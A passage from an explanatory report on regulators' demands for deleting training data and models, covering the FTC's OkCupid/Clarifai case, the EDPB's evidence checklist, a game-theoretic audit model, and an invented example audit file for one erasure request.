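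*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions in court and lost on 11 June 2026. The Seoul Administrative Court held that users who had agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the scoring. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reported that the company was considering an appeal. Because the case concerned the sanctions on Kakao Pay, it did not directly test the order against Alipay. The commission's announcement also does not explain how Alipay had to prove that the model was gone.

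### The FTC's retreat

The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, announced on 30 March 2026, required no deletion. That day, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained open. The FTC had also left deletion out of a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, deletion had been common in privacy settlements, including those with Amazon, General Motors and Weight Watchers.

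The FTC is also reviewing its earlier enforcement for anything that unduly burdens AI innovation, as the White House recommended in July 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit links this review to the FTC's decision to set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr, though that case did not involve deletion. Another law firm, Proskauer, describes the FTC's wider change of direction as "less retreat than triage", with narrower remedies chosen case by case. Two settlements are weak evidence of a lasting policy on deletion, but an American company that trains a model on misused data now has less reason to expect that it will have to delete the model.

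### The Clarifai case

The OkCupid settlement arose from a 2014 request by Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Zeiler wrote to one of those founders that OkCupid must have a huge amount of useful data. According to the FTC, the site gave Clarifai access to nearly 3 million user photos, with location and other information, and set no formal limits on how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid's privacy policy had promised to tell users about this kind of sharing and let them opt out.

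The FTC opened an investigation after a New York Times article in 2019. The agency alleges that OkCupid and Match hid the sharing and tried to obstruct the investigation. The settlement permanently bars them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. They pay nothing because the FTC has no power to impose penalties for these violations. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy settlements, this one requires no continuing compliance programme and imposes no duty to notify anyone.

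The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement with OkCupid does not bind Clarifai. An order against OkCupid could not have forced Clarifai to destroy its models, but the FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to do so. It imposed a similar requirement on Rite Aid.

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models it had trained with the photos and had not passed the data to anyone else. The formal certification, as Reuters describes it, covers the photos but not the models. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

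An outsider can verify almost none of this. Someone whose photo was in the set can't query a model that is no longer available, and has no earlier test result from it to compare with a new model's. A membership test on Clarifai's current models might find a trace of the photo, but finding none would be weak evidence that its influence is gone. No test can show that a company has destroyed every copy of a file.

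The word "models" is also unclear. If Clarifai started a later model from the weights of a deleted one, or used the deleted one to label new photographs, the later model could carry some influence from the OkCupid photos even though Clarifai never trained it on them directly. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether derived or licensed versions of the deleted models still exist.

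The FTC could find out more than the public by asking Clarifai for its training records and a list of every model trained on the photos, the customers who received each model, and any later models that started from it. Investigators could then compare the list with customers' records and with what former employees remember. The certification rests on Clarifai's word, but it gives some assurance because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime.

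Everalbum faced more scrutiny. It had to submit a compliance report within a year, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* reports that the FTC promised to publish it after the group asked. A published report is still the company's own account, but outsiders can check it for mistakes.

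### The evidence European authorities look for

In the EU, the provider has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells authorities not to accept a mere assertion that a model is anonymous, and its opinion lists what they should examine instead. The list was written for claims about whole models, but it is the closest thing to an official checklist for unlearning, because a claim that one person's data are gone from the weights is a narrower claim of the same kind.

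Authorities should look at how the provider designed the model and whether internal or external audits, including code reviews, confirm that the provider followed the design. They should consider how many tests the provider ran, how often, how good they were and which attacks they covered. The attacks the board names include membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text. Test reports should state the results and who ran the tests, when, how and how thoroughly.

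The file should also include the provider's data protection impact assessment, or its reasons for not doing one, and any advice from its data protection officer. The board also asks for the web addresses of training sources, the safeguards used for each source, and what the provider told customers about the remaining risks.

The list also includes the ratio of training data to weights. A high ratio suggests that the model can't have stored most of its training text, but the ratio would be the same whether or not the model had memorised a particular passage, such as the article about Anna Berg's treatment.

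If the authority can't confirm from all this that the provider's measures were effective, it may conclude that the provider has breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted any personal data. This is an advantage over the Clarifai case, where the company could decline to answer questions.

For a deletion claim, though, the list lacks two important items: results from the same tests run before the deletion, and evidence that the audited model is the one in service. Without the earlier results, passing the tests may only show that they are weak. The board says its list is not exhaustive, so authorities can ask for both items.

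Elsewhere in the opinion, the board suggests letting people report memorised data together with the prompts that produced it. The provider could then reproduce the problem and check whether an unlearning technique fixes it.

### What authorities have checked so far

In 2025, 32 authorities took part in a joint investigation of how organisations handle erasure requests. Nine carried out formal investigations, and the others mostly gathered facts by questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that the authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 replies. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The report, which does not examine AI models, describes seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, untrained staff, misuse of the exceptions and data left in backups.

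The choice of organisations probably explains part of this. Public bodies sent 431 of the replies, and about half of those bodies were local authorities. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Some may also have not replied because they feared an investigation, so those that did reply could be better than average.

Some of the findings are still relevant to models. Many organisations had no special procedure for backups and waited until new backups overwrote the old ones, much as a provider using prospective exclusion waits for the next model. Others claimed to have anonymised records when they had only masked them or replaced the names with codes. A provider's claim to have anonymised a model deserves at least as much suspicion as these claims about databases.

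Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the regulator that matters most to large AI providers, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily bring planned products to the commission, which tries to influence their design before launch. The report's observations on AI have separate headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for erasure or unlearning.

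Early advice makes sense because keeping data out of a model before training is far easier than removing it later, but it doesn't help someone whose data are already in a model. The regulator is still in discussions with the companies. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says it had recently been engaging with several of them about AI agents and related model training. The British regulator, the ICO, has taken a similar approach. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten AI developers have changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after the ICO intervened.

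### Whether compliance pays

A regulator can't inspect every deletion, so a provider's behaviour depends partly on how likely it thinks a violation is to be caught. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin and colleagues model this as a game between a provider and an auditor.

The provider chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by ε. A smaller ε means more thorough removal but a less accurate model, and the loss is

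Gη² / ε

where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G describes how sensitive the model is. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and pays c for each one. Leaving out a small correction for false alarms, the chance that at least one test exposes the provider is

1 − e^(−mε)

A provider that fails any test pays a fine p and has to redo the unlearning at a required level, ε₀. The auditor wants thorough unlearning, but also wants the fines to bring in more than the tests cost.

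The table shows the game at equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The figures come from the paper's equations and example values: G = 2,000, ε₀ = 0.1, a cost of 1 per test and a fine of 20. The number of tests is an average, so it may not be a whole number.

| Share of data deleted | ε the provider chooses | Tests the auditor runs | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
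| 2% | 0.084 | 6.16 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.35 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.23 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.176 | 7.15 | 72% |

Lin and colleagues' main result is that an auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. More deletions make thorough unlearning more damaging, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect. They call this a paradox and suggest that it fits a recent reduction in audits in China.

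In this example, the number of tests falls by less than 3% while the deleted share grows fivefold. The fall begins only when people delete more than about 4.5% of the data. At the rate Bourtoule and colleagues cite, one request per million records, thorough unlearning would take almost no resources in this game, and the auditor would hardly test at all.

The paper's formula also overstates the chance of detection. At ε = 0.1 and with a negligible δ, no test result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely after unlearning as after full retraining. A test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can therefore flag at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones, whereas the formula, with the correction for false alarms, gives about 10%. The auditor could barely distinguish this provider from one that had retrained perfectly.

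In the first row of the table, the provider does better than the required 0.1 but still has a 40% chance of a fine, because the game treats any ε above zero as a violation. A real rule would need a tolerance and a test that can distinguish 0.08 from 0.12.

Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor does better by announcing the number of tests in advance, since the provider then reacts to the announcement. This finding seems more robust, because an auditor that can commit to a number could always announce the one it would have chosen in secret. But an auditor that cares mostly about money would announce fewer tests, and the provider would then unlearn less thoroughly. The calculations use a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, so they illustrate the argument but can't predict what a particular fine would achieve.

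The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but actual fines are often small. The EDPB's examples from erasure cases include 6,000 euros for a Dutch company that ignored requests and 70,000 euros, after an appeal, for a Finnish parking company with several violations. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, 1.3% of EU investigations between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

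Retraining the 7-billion-weight FlexOlmo model takes about 37,000 processor-hours, or $74,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A provider that weighed this cost only against the expected fine might well decide not to retrain. The threat of losing the model would give it a much stronger reason to retrain, even if regulators rarely carried out that threat.

### An audit file for one request

The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't list the documents that would demonstrate removal from a model. The following file is an invented example for an EU provider that has decided to grant a request in full.

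On 1 March Anna Berg asks the provider of a language model to erase everything about her treatment for alcoholism. The provider finds a newspaper article, two blogs and a forum thread about the treatment in its training data. It adds an output filter on 4 March, and on 24 May it replaces the model with one retrained without the four documents.

The last column shows whether the law requires each item, an authority recommends it, or only researchers have proposed it.

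| Item | What the file contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Notice of 20 March extending the deadline, with reasons, and the final answer of 24 May | Required |
| Request log | Date, decision, legal ground and the staff responsible | Recommended by the EDPB |
| Search record | Search terms, places searched and the four documents found | Recommended by the EDPB |
| Dataset erasure | Deletion of the four documents on 5 March | Erasure required; an automatic record of it recommended by the EDPB |
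| Notices to recipients | Letters to two companies that had received the dataset | Required unless impossible or disproportionate |
| Backups | A list for repeating the deletion if the provider restores an old copy | Recommended by the EDPB |
| Test of the old model | 200 prompts, of which 12 revealed the treatment | Recommended by CNIL |
| Test of the new model | The same 200 prompts, none of which revealed it, with the tester, date and method | Recommended by the EDPB for anonymity claims |
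| Membership test | Results for the four documents before and after, with the false positive rate | Before-and-after comparison proposed by researchers |
| Training evidence | Logs and checkpoints, with hashes published during training, so that an auditor can repeat steps | Proposed by researchers |
| Link to the live product | Hash of the audited weights and proofs for a sample of public answers | Proposed by researchers |
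| Old versions | Date of withdrawal and messages asking customers to replace their copies | Recommended by CNIL |
| Side effects | Accuracy for small groups before and after | Proposed by researchers |

All the required items concern letters and databases, so a provider could complete them without anyone examining the model. The law may well require the provider to remove Anna Berg's data from the weights too, but it does not say what evidence must show that it has done so.

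The two prompt tests probably give the most useful evidence for the least effort. If the new model still revealed the treatment in 6% of attempts, as the old one did, the chance of seeing no disclosure in 200 independent attempts would be about four in a million, so something has clearly changed. However, the result is also compatible with a remaining rate of up to about 1.5% for prompts of this kind, and other kinds of prompt might reveal the treatment more often. The tester must also switch off the output filter, or the result may reflect the filter and not the new weights.

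If the provider had updated the weights instead of retraining, the file would need to include the name of the method and, if the method is certified, ε, δ and the reference procedure. It should then also include new test results after every compression or further training run.

The file itself creates a privacy problem, because it contains Anna Berg's name, the search terms and 12 answers about her treatment. The GDPR lets a provider keep data it needs for legal claims, which could justify keeping some of this for a time. The provider should store the file separately from any training data, limit who can read it, and set a date for deleting it.
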